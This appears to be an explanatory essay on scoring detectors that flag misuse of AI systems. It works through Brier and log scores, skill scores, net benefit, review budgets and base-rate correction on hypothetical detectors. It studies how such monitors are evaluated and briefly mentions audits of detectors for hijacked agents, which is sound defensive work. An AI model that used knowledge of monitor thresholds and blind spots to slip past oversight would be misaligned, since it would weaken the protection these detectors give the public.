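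A detector that answers only yes or no in effect assigns a probability of 1 or 0, so more than half of its flags must be right for it to score better than one that never raises an alarm. If detector A reported its flags this way, its total squared error would equal its number of mistakes, 440.

### Finley's tornadoes

Weather forecasters met this problem in 1884, after Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had spent three months predicting whether tornadoes would occur in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Ebert and Milne (2022) recount the case in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*.

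| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Not predicted | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, and he reported this as a great success. Critics replied that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never predicted a tornado. One wrote anonymously to *Science* that someone who knew nothing about tornadoes could do very well that way.

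Gilbert, one of the critics, also explained why Finley's forecasts were useful. If Finley had issued his 100 warnings at random, about 1.8 of them would have been followed by a tornado. Instead, 28 were, about 15 times as many. Similarly, 500 random flags among the million exchanges would catch 0.05 harmful ones on average, while detector A catches 80.

Much of Finley's poor showing came from having to answer yes or no. His 95 mistakes give a total squared error of 95, against 51 for never predicting a tornado. Suppose he had instead stated a 28% chance on the 100 occasions when he gave a warning, and 0.85% on the others. His total would have been about 43, better than silence, with exactly the same knowledge of the weather. (These percentages come from his own results, so he couldn't have known them in advance.)

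### Why raw Brier scores look good on rare events

A constant forecast at the base rate π has a mean squared error of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when half of all cases are harmful, 0.09 when a tenth are, and about 0.0001 at the base rate of the million exchanges. As events become rarer, even an uninformative forecast scores close to zero. The best rain forecasts for Niamey scored 0.206, about 570 times A-prime's mean of 0.000361, but only the rain forecasts improved on a constant forecast.

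Brier scores from different data sets are not comparable. Hoessly (2025) demonstrates this in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, using simulated patients whose true risks are known. About 7% of them had osteoporosis, and forecasts that overstated this risk by ten percentage points had a median Brier score of 0.064. About 26% smoked, and forecasts that gave each person's exact probability of smoking scored 0.168. The exact forecasts scored far worse because smoking was more common and harder to predict.

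Comparing scores across populations can mislead even when the base rates match. In two of Hoessly's simulations, the event happened to half of all people on average. Forecasts with errors of up to 20 percentage points scored better in one population (0.179) than perfect forecasts did in another (0.200), where more people had risks near one half. Likewise, if one misuse test set contains blunt requests for weapons help and another contains ambiguous chemistry questions, a detector will score better on the blunt requests even if both sets are 1% harmful.

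People can exploit this when they choose what to forecast. Users of the forecasting website studied in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) could lower their Brier scores by picking easy questions, so the paper compared each user's score with the average on the same question. The equivalent for misuse detectors is to run every detector on the same exchanges.

Hoessly also points out that a low Brier score doesn't prove good calibration, and that a score near the constant forecast's doesn't prove a model is useless. A-prime, for example, scores 0.000361 without being well calibrated. Even perfect forecasts score close to the constant forecast when most true risks are close to the average. Detector A's total of 87.2 is not far below 100.0, although a flag from it multiplies the odds of harm by about 1,900.

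Hoessly also warns that a Brier score of 0 is more likely to indicate an error than a perfect model, since most medical outcomes depend partly on chance. That warning applies less strongly to misuse, because reviewers often judge whether an exchange is harmful from the same text the detector receives. A very good detector might therefore legitimately score close to 0.

### Skill scores

A skill score puts a detector's loss on a scale set by the constant base-rate forecast:

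skill = 1 − detector's loss / constant forecast's loss

A perfect detector scores 100%, a constant forecast at the base rate scores 0%, and scores have no lower limit. The general idea is to compare how much a forecaster improved on chance with how much improvement was possible. Ebert and Milne trace this idea through Brier and Allen in 1951 back to Gilbert's reply to Finley.

Detector A has a Brier skill of 12.8%, and A-prime has about −261%. The negative skill means that A-prime scores worse than the reference forecast, even though its raw Brier score is tiny. Its flags are still useful, because recalibration would raise its skill to 12.8% as well.

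Even after recalibration, detector A's skill is only 12.8%, although it catches 80% of rare misuse, because its precision is only 16%. For a calibrated detector with one high score and one low score, Brier skill on rare events is approximately the detection rate times the precision, here 0.8 × 0.16, so it can hardly exceed the precision. If misuse became ten times as common and detector A's error rates stayed the same, its precision would rise to 66% and its skill, after recalibration, to about 52%. If misuse became ten times rarer, its skill would fall to about 1.5%. Skill scores from populations with different base rates are therefore not directly comparable either.

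### Brier score or log score?

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. His example is an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who calls the event impossible gets a better expected Brier score than one who says 1 in 400, because 1/400 is more than twice the true probability, and so further from it than zero is. Jewson considers this plainly wrong, because a forecast of "impossible" is completely wrong every time the event happens, while 1 in 400 is a fair attempt at estimating a very small number. Hoessly discusses a similar example but draws the milder conclusion that the Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although people often don't.

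Jewson recommends the log score, which depends on ratios between probabilities. Here are both scores for the million exchanges, using natural logarithms.

| | Total squared error | Brier skill | Total log score | Log skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.0001 | 100.0 | 0% | 1,021 | 0% |
| Detector A | 87.2 | 12.8% | 456 | 55% |
| A-prime | 361.0 | −261% | 1,212 | −19% |
| Always 0 | 100.0 | 0% | infinite | minus infinity |

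Detector A does much better under the log score. It raises the probability of its 80 true alerts from 0.0001 to 0.16, a factor of 1,600, which cuts the log penalty for each from 9.2 to 1.8. The squared error for each falls only from 1.00 to 0.71. The log score also ranks the silent detector last, where most people would want it. A-prime still does worse than the constant forecast, but the log score leaves more room for exaggeration. The detector could give the 500 flagged exchanges probabilities of up to about 0.84 before it did worse than the constant forecast, compared with 0.32 under the Brier score.

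Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, gives a more theoretical argument for the log score. He requires scores to be additive, to depend only on what was actually observed, and to be strictly proper. He shows that only the log score meets all three requirements, and that the Brier score for a single event is a second-order approximation to it. For misuse detectors, the requirement about observations can't by itself rule out the Brier score, because when an exchange can only be harmful or harmless, the Brier score also depends only on the probability assigned to what happened.

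The approximation helps explain why the two scores diverge on rare events. For small errors, the extra log penalty for stating x when the true probability is q is about (x − q)² / (2q(1 − q)). The log score divides the squared error by a quantity that shrinks as q approaches zero, so the same small error receives a penalty about 2,500 times as large when the true probability is 0.0001 as when it is one half.

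The main objection to the log score is its infinite penalty for a harmful exchange scored at exactly 0. Detector A would incur that penalty on all 20 of its misses if it rounded its low score down to 0, although its flags would stay the same and its Brier score would barely change. Jewson accepts the infinite penalty because nobody can ever be completely certain. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* used the Brier score instead, because forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 were fairly common in its data. The log score would have required replacing them with less extreme numbers, and it was hard to justify one replacement over another.

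The value used to replace the rounded zeros can change the grade considerably. Detector A's log skill is 51% if an analyst uses one in a million, but 24% with one in a trillion. A developer who wants to use the log score should therefore build a minimum probability into the detector before testing it.

Serafini and colleagues suggest choosing a score based on how dangerous overconfidence would be. They lean towards the log score for alarm systems, where a confident but wrong forecast could lead to deaths, and think the Brier score may suit less dangerous uses. Reporting both seems sensible for misuse detectors, since a large difference between them is a sign that the result depends heavily on how one treats very small probabilities.

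### When only a few events have happened

With only a handful of events, neither score is much help in deciding which forecast is better. Serafini and colleagues imagined dividing a region into 10,000 cells and compared two forecasts of the chance of an earthquake in each cell, one of 0.001 and the other a third of that. They declared a winner only if a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero.

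When the true probability was 0.001, about 10 cells would have an earthquake on average. The Brier score was inconclusive in 79% of cases and the log score in 70%. Each favored the wrong forecast in only 0.05% of cases. When the lower forecast was true, only about three cells would have an earthquake on average, and both scores were inconclusive in about 85% of cases. At the base rate of the million exchanges, a developer would need to label 100,000 random exchanges to expect 10 harmful ones. Detectors that discriminate well may be easier to tell apart than these constant forecasts.

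Small samples can also make a good detector score worse than one that never raises an alarm. In one of Hoessly's simulations, with 300 people whose risks ranged from 0 to 20%, perfect forecasts scored worse than the constant forecast 6% of the time. The problem is much greater for detector A, because about 45% of random samples of 10,000 exchanges would contain none of its true alerts. In nearly all of those samples, it would have a worse Brier score than a detector that always outputs 0.

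Scoring forecasters against one another can reward them for stating probabilities they don't believe. Earthquake researchers had used a "parimutuel gambling score", in which forecasters bet according to their probabilities and split the pool. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with three or more forecasters. If the others state probabilities that are too high on average, a forecaster can gain by stating one that is too low. Ranking misuse detectors this way would encourage developers to state probabilities that differ from the other developers', whatever they believed.

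### Measures for yes-or-no alerts

Some detectors report only a verdict, so there are no probabilities to score. For yes-or-no forecasts like these, Ebert and Milne recommend the Peirce skill score, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Finley's forecasts score 0.52, and detector A scores 0.80.

They favour the Peirce score because it corrects for chance, judges predictions against events rather than events against predictions, and gives more weight to misses when events are rare. They illustrate the weighting with two forecasters who each predict 5 events correctly and make 6 mistakes. The forecaster with one miss and five false alarms scores 0.82, while the one with five misses and one false alarm scores 0.50, though both are 98.8% accurate.

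The base rate alone determines this weight, which is a weakness. In the million exchanges, one miss lowers the Peirce score as much as 9,999 false alarms. A detector that caught all 100 harmful exchanges but also flagged 10% of the harmless ones would score 0.90 and beat detector A, even though only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. Doolittle complained in 1885 that Peirce's method put very little weight on how many predictions came true. Ebert and Milne consider that a virtue in a measure of forecasting skill, but a team that has to review 100,000 flags would probably agree with Doolittle.

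In 2011, Ferro and Stephenson proposed two further measures in *Extremal Dependence Indices*. They were responding to a different difficulty. When they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event at a Scottish weather station, the detection and false alarm rates both sank towards zero and the odds ratio grew towards infinity. Most measures become uninformative in this way as events get more extreme. Their indices instead reflect how quickly performance declines. With d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the simpler one, the extremal dependence index (EDI), is

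EDI = (log f − log d) / (log f + log d)

A detector that flags at random scores 0, because f and d are then equal, and the maximum score is 1. The symmetric version (SEDI) adds terms for 1 − f and 1 − d, so swapping the labels "event" and "non-event" doesn't change the score. If the error rates stay the same, neither score depends on the base rate, so both are useful for tracking a detector while the amount of misuse changes.

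Detector A has an EDI of 0.94 and a SEDI of 0.95, but Ferro and Stephenson say that analysts should adjust the threshold until the number of flags equals the number of events before calculating these scores. Detector A raises 500 flags for 100 harmful exchanges. If the developer kept a random 100 of those flags, about 16 would mark harmful exchanges and the EDI would fall to 0.67. Matching the two numbers also requires knowing how many harmful exchanges there were, including those that nobody found.

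Without that adjustment, the indices can favour indiscriminate flagging. Any detector that catches all misuse and flags some, but not all, harmless traffic gets the maximum EDI of 1, even if it flags 10% of that traffic. The SEDI is undefined if any of the four cells is empty, as often happens in small tests. Both indices also suit rainfall better than misuse, because meteorologists can raise the threshold for "heavy rain" gradually and measure how performance declines, whereas misuse has no such natural scale.

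### Scoring only the attacks

Testing a detector only on harmful exchanges to avoid all these difficulties would reward it for raising alarms too often. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They point out that the public tends to judge forecasters after disasters, such as the 2008 financial crisis, and seldom checks how often the same people predicted disasters that never came.

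In a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, an ideal forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67, while an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each ideal forecast had an error of 6.96. When only the largest 5% of outcomes were counted, the extremist scored better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecaster.

The same reversal happens with the detectors in the running example.

| | Total squared error, 100 harmful exchanges only | Total squared error, all 1,000,000 exchanges |
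|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 76.4 | 87.2 |
| A-prime | 20.8 | 361.0 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 999,900 |

A proper score stops being proper when its weight depends on the outcome. Suppose an analyst multiplies the squared error by w for harmful exchanges and leaves it unchanged for harmless ones. A detector that estimates the probability of harm as q then gets its best expected score by reporting wq / (wq + 1 − q). With a weight of 9,999, a detector that estimates 0.0001 for an ordinary exchange scores best by reporting 0.5. An attack-only test gives harmless exchanges no weight, so the best report is always 1. Proper weighted scores put the weight on ranges of probability or of possible values rather than on the observed outcome.

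Sorting the results by outcome can also mislead. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, prompting everyone to ask whether the forecast had predicted this. Even a calibrated forecast will seem too low on such days. Detector A is perfectly calibrated, but its average score on the 100 harmful exchanges is only 0.13, which looks like gross underconfidence. Lerch and colleagues advise grouping cases by the forecast instead, as a reliability diagram does.

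They also find that the dilemma is most serious when events are hard to predict. If a detector's honest scores for nearly all harmful exchanges were already close to 1, inflating them would gain little. Attack-only test sets can still properly be used to measure the detection rate at a threshold that the developer has already set using harmless traffic.

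## How should false alarms be weighed against misses?

A developer who sets a threshold has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more harmful exchange. The Brier score and the log score both contain assumptions about that judgement, though neither takes it as an input. Decision theory expresses the judgement as a single number, the cost threshold, which makes those assumptions visible.

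### The cost threshold

Suppose a false alarm wastes a review that costs $10, and missing a harmful exchange costs $990 more than catching it. If an exchange is harmful with probability q, flagging it wastes $10 with probability 1 − q, and ignoring it loses $990 with probability q. Flagging is cheaper on average when 10(1 − q) is less than 990q, which is true whenever q is above 1%. With F for the cost of a false alarm and M for the cost of a miss, the cost threshold is

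c = F / (F + M)

Acting on an exchange has a lower expected cost than ignoring it when its probability of harm is above the threshold c. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm, so a developer can set it without dollar figures by deciding how many wasted reviews it would accept to catch one harmful exchange. Accepting 99 wasted reviews gives a threshold of 1%, accepting 999 gives 0.1%, and accepting 1 gives 50%.

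M should include only the harm that a flag would prevent. In *Weighted Brier Score*, Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) derive the threshold from four losses, one for each possible outcome. M is the loss from a miss minus the loss from a true alert, and F is the loss from a false alarm minus the loss from a correct dismissal. The threshold also depends on the action. Sending an exchange to a larger classifier costs far less than a human review, so it is worth doing at a much lower probability of misuse. Closing an account needs a higher threshold because closing an innocent user's account is a serious mistake.

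If a detector is calibrated, its score is the probability q, and the developer should flag exactly the exchanges that score above c. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proves this by finding the threshold at which a small change in either direction no longer reduces the expected loss. Of the 500 exchanges that detector A flags, 16% are harmful, so the developer should review all of them if c is 1% and act on none if c is 50%.

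### Net benefit and a second detector

Net benefit puts true alerts and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = true alerts − false alarms × c / (1 − c)

The fraction c / (1 − c) equals F / M, so it converts false alarms into an equivalent number of harmful exchanges. A detector that never flags anything has a net benefit of zero. Medical researchers often plot net benefit against the threshold c and call the result a decision curve.

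Detector B is more sensitive than detector A. Out of the same million exchanges, it flags 90 harmful ones and 5,000 harmless ones. It catches 10 more harmful exchanges than detector A but raises 4,580 more false alarms, or 458 wasted reviews for each extra catch. Detector B is better if catching one harmful exchange matters more than avoiding 458 wasted reviews, and detector A is better if it matters less.

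The table gives the net benefit per million exchanges, assuming that detector B is also calibrated, with a score of about 0.018 for the exchanges it flags and 0.00001 for the others.

| Cost threshold | Wasted reviews that one catch is worth | Detector A | A-prime | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 85.0 |
| 0.22% | 458 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| 1% | 99 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 39.5 |
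| 10% | 9 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | −340 | 0 |

Detectors A and A-prime have the same net benefit at every threshold up to 16%, because the developer flags the same 500 exchanges with either. Above 16%, the developer stops acting on detector A's flags but keeps acting on A-prime's. At a threshold of 50%, a false alarm counts as much as a miss, so A-prime's net benefit is 80 correct flags minus 420 false alarms, or −340, and the developer would do better without it.

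Neither detector is worth using when the value of a catch is very low or very high. If one catch is worth fewer than about five wasted reviews, the developer should flag nothing. If it is worth more than about 99,500 wasted reviews, reviewing all the traffic is better than relying on detector B.

Developers sometimes choose how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm without saying so. Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds for their cyberattack probes by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. The weights are 5 for the miss rate, 50 for the false alarm rate on ordinary harmless prompts, and 2 for the false alarm rate on deliberately difficult harmless prompts. Because these weights apply to rates, the weight of each individual mistake depends on how many exchanges are harmful. Among the million exchanges, one miss raises the miss rate by 1/100, which adds 0.05 to the sum. One ordinary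 false alarm raises its rate by 1/999,900, which adds 0.00005. A miss therefore counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary false alarm, and detector B would beat detector A. If half of the exchanges were harmful, the same weights would make an ordinary false alarm count ten times as much as a miss.

### What the Brier and log scores assume about costs

The Brier score is twice the average loss from false alarms and misses, with equal weight on every cost threshold from 0 to 1. At threshold c, with the two costs scaled to sum to 1, a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. A developer who follows the score flags an exchange when its score x is above c. If the exchange is harmless, the developer loses c at every threshold below x, which averages to x²/2 over the full range from 0 to 1. If it is harmful, the developer loses 1 − c at every threshold above x, which averages to (1 − x)²/2. These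 losses are half of the squared errors, x² and (1 − x)², that the Brier score averages.

The result goes back to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, but sources disagree about the factor of two. Flores and colleagues use the same costs, c and 1 − c, yet their Theorem 2.4 equates the Brier score with the average loss, apparently omitting the 2, while the proof in their appendix ends with twice the average. A detector that always scores 0 shows that the 2 is needed, because it misses all 100 harmful exchanges at an average cost of one half, which gives an average loss of 50 and a total squared error of 100. Zhu and colleagues also find that the average loss is half the Brier score. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, need no constant because they scale the two costs to add up to 2. Omitting the constant never changes which detector scores better, but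 it would make a conversion from Brier score to money wrong by a factor of two.

Equal weight on every decision threshold is a strange assumption for misuse. Half of the weight falls on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 1% falls on thresholds below 1%, where a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Most of detector A's Brier score comes from thresholds above 16%, where the developer doesn't act on any of its flags. The detector's total squared error is 87.2, so its average loss is half of that, 43.6, and these thresholds contribute about 35.3 of it.

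The log score averages the same losses with a weight of 1 / (c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. This gives equal weight to equal steps in the log odds, so the range from 0.01% to 0.1% gets about as much weight as the range from 0.1% to 1%. That seems closer to what a misuse team needs, though the log score also gives heavy weight to thresholds near 100%, where a false alarm is far worse than a miss.

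Detector A does better than detector B on both scores, with a total squared error of 87.2 against 98.4 and a total log score of 456 against 577. A team that considers one catch worth 1,000 wasted reviews would choose the wrong detector if it relied on either score.

### The medical case against the Brier score

Medical statisticians have criticised the Brier score for this reason. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) considers cancer surgery in which 20% of patients have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly benign, but missing the spread leads to a recurrence. The paper therefore concentrates on low probability thresholds for removing them, such as 5%, where a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

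| | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 50% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| Test with 95% sensitivity, 50% specificity | 0.410 | 0.169 |
| Treat nobody | 0.200 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 0.800 | 0.158 |
| Risk model that overestimates | 0.171 | 0.158 |
| Risk model that underestimates | 0.154 | 0.148 |

Sensitivity is the medical term for the detection rate, and specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. Net benefit here is a share of all patients, so its highest possible value is 0.20.

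The Brier score gives the wrong order in all four of the table's scenarios. It ranks the specific test above the sensitive one, although the sensitive test misses far fewer patients. It ranks treating nobody above treating everybody, although treating everybody would be the safer default. When Assel and colleagues compare both tests with the risk model that overestimates, the Brier score ranks the specific test first, while net benefit ranks it last. The Brier score also ranks the model that underestimates risk above the one that overestimates it, though underestimating is the more dangerous error in this setting.

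The comparison of default treatments is the weakest of the four. Treating everybody gets a very poor Brier score only because the calculation assigns each patient a 100% chance of disease. A doctor who gave every patient the correct average risk of 20% would also treat everybody at a threshold of 5%, but would have a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.20 for treating nobody. The comparison of tests is harder to dismiss, because the specific test still has the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139, even when the calculation replaces yes and no with the correct probabilities. Detectors A and B show the same reversal.

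Assel and colleagues have used the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building models, and they don't reject it altogether. They acknowledge that net benefit requires a subjective choice of a range of thresholds, which set how false alarms are weighed against misses. But they argue that using any prediction to make decisions requires a judgement of this kind.

### Scoring over a limited range of costs

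Flores and colleagues reply that the fault lies in the range of thresholds, and that a score can average over a narrower one. Their bounded Brier score starts with a lowest and a highest plausible cost threshold, a and b. The analyst raises every score below a to a and lowers every score above b to b, then does the same to the outcomes, so that 0 becomes a and 1 becomes b. The bounded score is

(mean squared error of the adjusted scores − mean squared error of the adjusted outcomes) / (b − a)

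Subtracting the second error removes the penalty that the adjustment would give even a perfect detector. The result is twice the average loss between a and b. When a is 0 and b is 1, this is the ordinary Brier score.

Flores and colleagues simulated the medical example again with thresholds from 5% to 20%. The sensitive test now had the best score, 0.12, and treating nobody had the worst, 0.35. The ranking was close to the ranking by net benefit at 5%, except that treating everybody did worse because it has no net benefit at 20%. The simulation may contain an error, because the model labelled "well calibrated" had a worse Brier score (0.17) than the one labelled "underestimating risk" (0.15). That shouldn't happen in a million simulated cases if the two models rank patients identically. The scores for the two tests and for treating everybody or nobody don't depend on these models and agree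 with a direct calculation.

In a study of real breast cancer data, narrowing the range of thresholds changed which model was best. Guidelines disagree about whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues built a 2% threshold into one model's training. Its Brier score, which covers all thresholds, was much worse than the standard version's (0.0415 against 0.0263), but between 1.66% and 3% it was the best of the four models they tested.

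A bounded score excludes any miscalibration that wouldn't change a decision at a threshold within its range. With a range of 0.1% to 10%, the adjustment lowers both detector A's 0.16 and A-prime's 0.9 to 0.10, so the two detectors have the same bounded score. All of A-prime's 273.8 points of miscalibration come from thresholds between 16% and 90%. Raising the upper limit to 50% would include about a fifth of those points. Flores and colleagues prove that the bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, since all detector scores above the range count the same, as do all those below it.

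This leniency is reasonable if the developer uses the scores only to decide which exchanges to review, but dangerous if the developer later uses them for a harsher action. A-prime would pass a test designed for reviews at 1%. If the developer then used its scores to close accounts whenever the probability was above 50%, it would close accounts over 420 harmless exchanges. The range should therefore cover every action that depends on the score. The bounded score still penalises underconfidence that changes decisions within the range. If the range is 0.1% to 10% and a copy of detector A gives its flagged exchanges a score of 0.0005, the developer would ignore all of them at every threshold in the range. The copy's average loss would be 95.0, compared with 40.2 for detector A.

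When misuse is rare, the weighting of thresholds within the range can matter as much as the range's limits. Suppose a developer is sure only that one catch is worth between 99 and 9,999 wasted reviews, so c lies between 0.01% and 1%. If every value of c gets equal weight, about 91% of the weight falls on thresholds above 0.1%, and detector A is clearly better, with an average loss of 22.0 against 35.2 for detector B. If equal steps in log-odds get equal weight instead, as in the bounded log score that Flores and colleagues also propose, the detectors are almost equal, with losses of 20.9 for A and 20.8 for B. Weighting by log-odds seems more natural when the uncertainty spans a factor of 100.

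The weighted Brier score of Zhu and colleagues replaces the fixed range with a smooth curve that weights some thresholds more than others. For a disease where missing a case is about seven times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, they suggest a curve that peaks at a threshold of 12.5%. The score remains strictly proper as long as every threshold has some weight, and it still splits into MCB, DSC and UNC.

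In one of their simulations, two calibrated models had the same AUROC (0.831) and the same Brier score, but one had a higher net benefit at a threshold of 30%. That model also did better on a weighted score that emphasised lower thresholds, with 0.073 against 0.096 (lower is better). Making it overconfident did not change its net benefit at 30%, but slightly worsened its weighted score, to 0.076.

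The curve has to suit the problem. One of the curves that peak at 12.5% has an average threshold of 20%, which is too high for most misuse reviews. With that curve, the weighted loss is 66 for detector A, 80 for a detector that never flags anything, and 100 for A-prime. A-prime therefore scores worse than a detector that never flags anything, even though it is as good as detector A for a team that reviews everything with at least a 1% chance of harm.

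Flores and colleagues prefer fixed limits because experts can often say which thresholds are implausible but can't easily say how spread out a curve should be. Zhu and colleagues think an approximate curve is enough, since similar curves gave the same model rankings on their real data.

### When the team can read only a fixed number

All of this assumes that the developer can decide on each exchange separately. A team that can read only 500 exchanges a day can't do so, because reading one means leaving out another. Flores and colleagues show that the price of a miss then has no effect on which detector is better. If the team reads K exchanges and T of them are harmful, it has K − T false alarms, and the number of misses is the total number of harmful exchanges minus T. With costs of c and 1 − c, the total loss is

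c × K + (1 − c) × (number of harmful exchanges) − T

Only T depends on the detector, so the best detector puts the largest number of harmful exchanges in its top K, whatever c is.

If the million exchanges arrive in one day and the team can read 500, detector A finds 80 harmful ones. Detector B gives the same score to all 5,090 exchanges it flags, so 500 of them picked at random would contain about 9 harmful ones. Detector B finds more than detector A only if the team can read more than about 4,530. Calibration makes no difference here, and A-prime is as good as detector A.

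Ranking measures therefore suit a fixed budget better than the Brier score does. In *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (2012), a simple statistical model had a higher AUROC than a decision tree (0.791 against 0.671) but a worse Brier score (0.328 against 0.231). The decision tree had the lower expected loss when the thresholds came from the models' stated probabilities, but the statistical model had the lower loss (0.188 against 0.248) when the thresholds fixed the share of cases to flag. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri conclude that AUROC is a sound measure when the share to flag varies evenly from none to all. But a misuse team reads only a tiny share of the traffic, so the number of harmful exchanges among the 500 ranked highest is more informative than the AUROC.

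Some developers limit false alarms instead of reviews. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) describes the aim as catching as much as possible while keeping the false alarm rate below a set limit. The limit can determine which detector is chosen, even if nobody has stated how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. If the limit is 0.1%, only detector A qualifies, but if it is 1%, both qualify and detector B catches more. Gao attributes the need for a limit to wasted reviews and wrongly blocked tasks, but the paper's experiments don't measure how much harm these do.

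He also warns that the limit must apply to the unit that people pay to review. If each step of an agent's task has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one. A developer who has each interrupted task reviewed would then pay for eight times as many reviews of harmless tasks as under a 5% limit per task.

Over a longer period, choosing a review budget also means choosing how many reviews a catch is worth. A team that has read detector A's 500 flags would need to read about 50,000 more exchanges to find the next harmful one. If it stops there, it has judged that one more catch isn't worth 50,000 reviews. A developer who chooses detector B and hires enough people to read its 5,090 flags has judged that a catch is worth at least 458 reviews.

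### Who can set the price of a catastrophic miss?

The cost of a false alarm is fairly easy to estimate from reviewers' wages and users' complaints. The cost of missing a request for weapons help is much harder to estimate, because most such requests probably lead to nothing and a few could contribute to a disaster. Nobody can currently measure, to within a factor of 100, the probability that a miss leads to an attack that a flag would have prevented. An error of that size can change which detector looks better. Suppose a review costs $10 and an attack would cause $10 billion of damage. If the probability is one in a million, the expected cost of a miss is $10,000, or 1,000 wasted reviews, and detector B is better. If it is one in 100 million, the expected cost is $100, or 10 wasted reviews, and detector A is better.

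Developers have to weigh misses against wasted reviews even when the harm seems too terrible to compare. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 wasted reviews, a developer should review every exchange when each has a one in 10,000 chance of being misuse. Treating a miss as infinitely bad would require reviewing every exchange however small that chance is. A developer who runs the service without reviewing everything has therefore accepted some limit on how bad a miss is.

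A single limit on wasted reviews per catch also can't suit all harmful exchanges. Assel and colleagues acknowledge that net benefit assumes the benefits and harms of treatment don't differ much between patients, apart from patients' preferences. The harm from misuse varies far more. If detector B's 10 extra catches are all crude phishing emails, 458 wasted reviews for each may be too many. But if one of them is a workable plan for a nerve agent, catching it would easily justify all 4,580 wasted reviews. Developers can reduce this problem by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm.

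Zhu and colleagues suggest showing doctors a series of patients with stated risks, asking whom they would treat, and inferring from their answers the risk thresholds above which they would treat. Experts on weapons or computer crime could judge exchanges in the same way. But they probably couldn't reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, and the choice between detectors A and B depends on differences of that size.

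Developers are poorly placed to decide alone how heavily to weigh a miss against a false alarm. They pay for the reviews and lose the users whom false alarms annoy, while most victims of an attack would have no dealings with them. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to give misses too little weight. Governments and independent experts have a better claim to speak for those victims, but they lose little from false alarms and may give misses too much weight. The figure of 458 wasted reviews per extra catch doesn't depend on the weight chosen, so a developer can publish it and let people who disagree about the weight see which detector they should prefer.

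## What happens when the test set holds far more misuse than real traffic?

Detector B's figure of 458 wasted reviews per extra catch depends on how rare misuse is. On a test set in which half of the exchanges are harmful, it would raise only one extra false alarm for every 22 extra catches. Developers build such test sets because random samples of real traffic contain too few harmful cases to measure a detection rate. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that mixed normal cases with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Moderation benchmarks such as Safety-Flag are balanced between harmful and harmless cases.

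Suppose a test set holds 100,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless exchanges, and the detectors' error rates stay the same. Detector A flags 80,000 of the harmful exchanges and 42 of the harmless ones, so 99.9% of its alerts are correct, compared with 16% among the million exchanges.

| | Half harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, detector A | 99.9% | 16% |
| Precision, detector B | 99.4% | 1.8% |
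| Brier skill, detector A | 67% | 12.8% |
| Brier skill, detector B | 81% | 1.6% |

The skill scores assume that the developer has calibrated each detector to the base rate in question. Detector B has the better Brier skill on the balanced test set but the worse one on real traffic, so a developer who relied on the test set would choose a different detector from one who scored the million exchanges.

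### Carrying a probability from one base rate to another

Let h be the share of harmful exchanges that get a particular score, and g the share of harmless exchanges that get it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an exchange with that score is harmful are

odds = π / (1 − π) × h / g

The ratio h / g doesn't involve the base rate. If the test set has a base rate of π₀ and real traffic has a base rate of π, only the first factor changes, so

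new odds = test odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

On the half-harmful test set, π₀ / (1 − π₀) is 1, so moving to a base rate of 1 in 10,000 divides all odds by 9,999. An exchange detector A flags has odds of being harmful of 80,000 to 42 on the test set, or about 1,905 to 1. Dividing by 9,999 gives odds of 0.19, or a probability of 0.19 / 1.19 = 0.16. An exchange it doesn't flag has a probability of 0.167 on the test set and 0.00002 after the correction. Both corrected probabilities match the scores that would make detector A calibrated on the million exchanges.

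If the developer calibrated detector A on the half-harmful set and deployed it without the correction, its probabilities would be far too high. Over the million exchanges, they would add up to about 167,000 expected harmful exchanges, when there are 100. The detector's total squared error would be about 28,200, and miscalibration would account for all but 87.2 of that.

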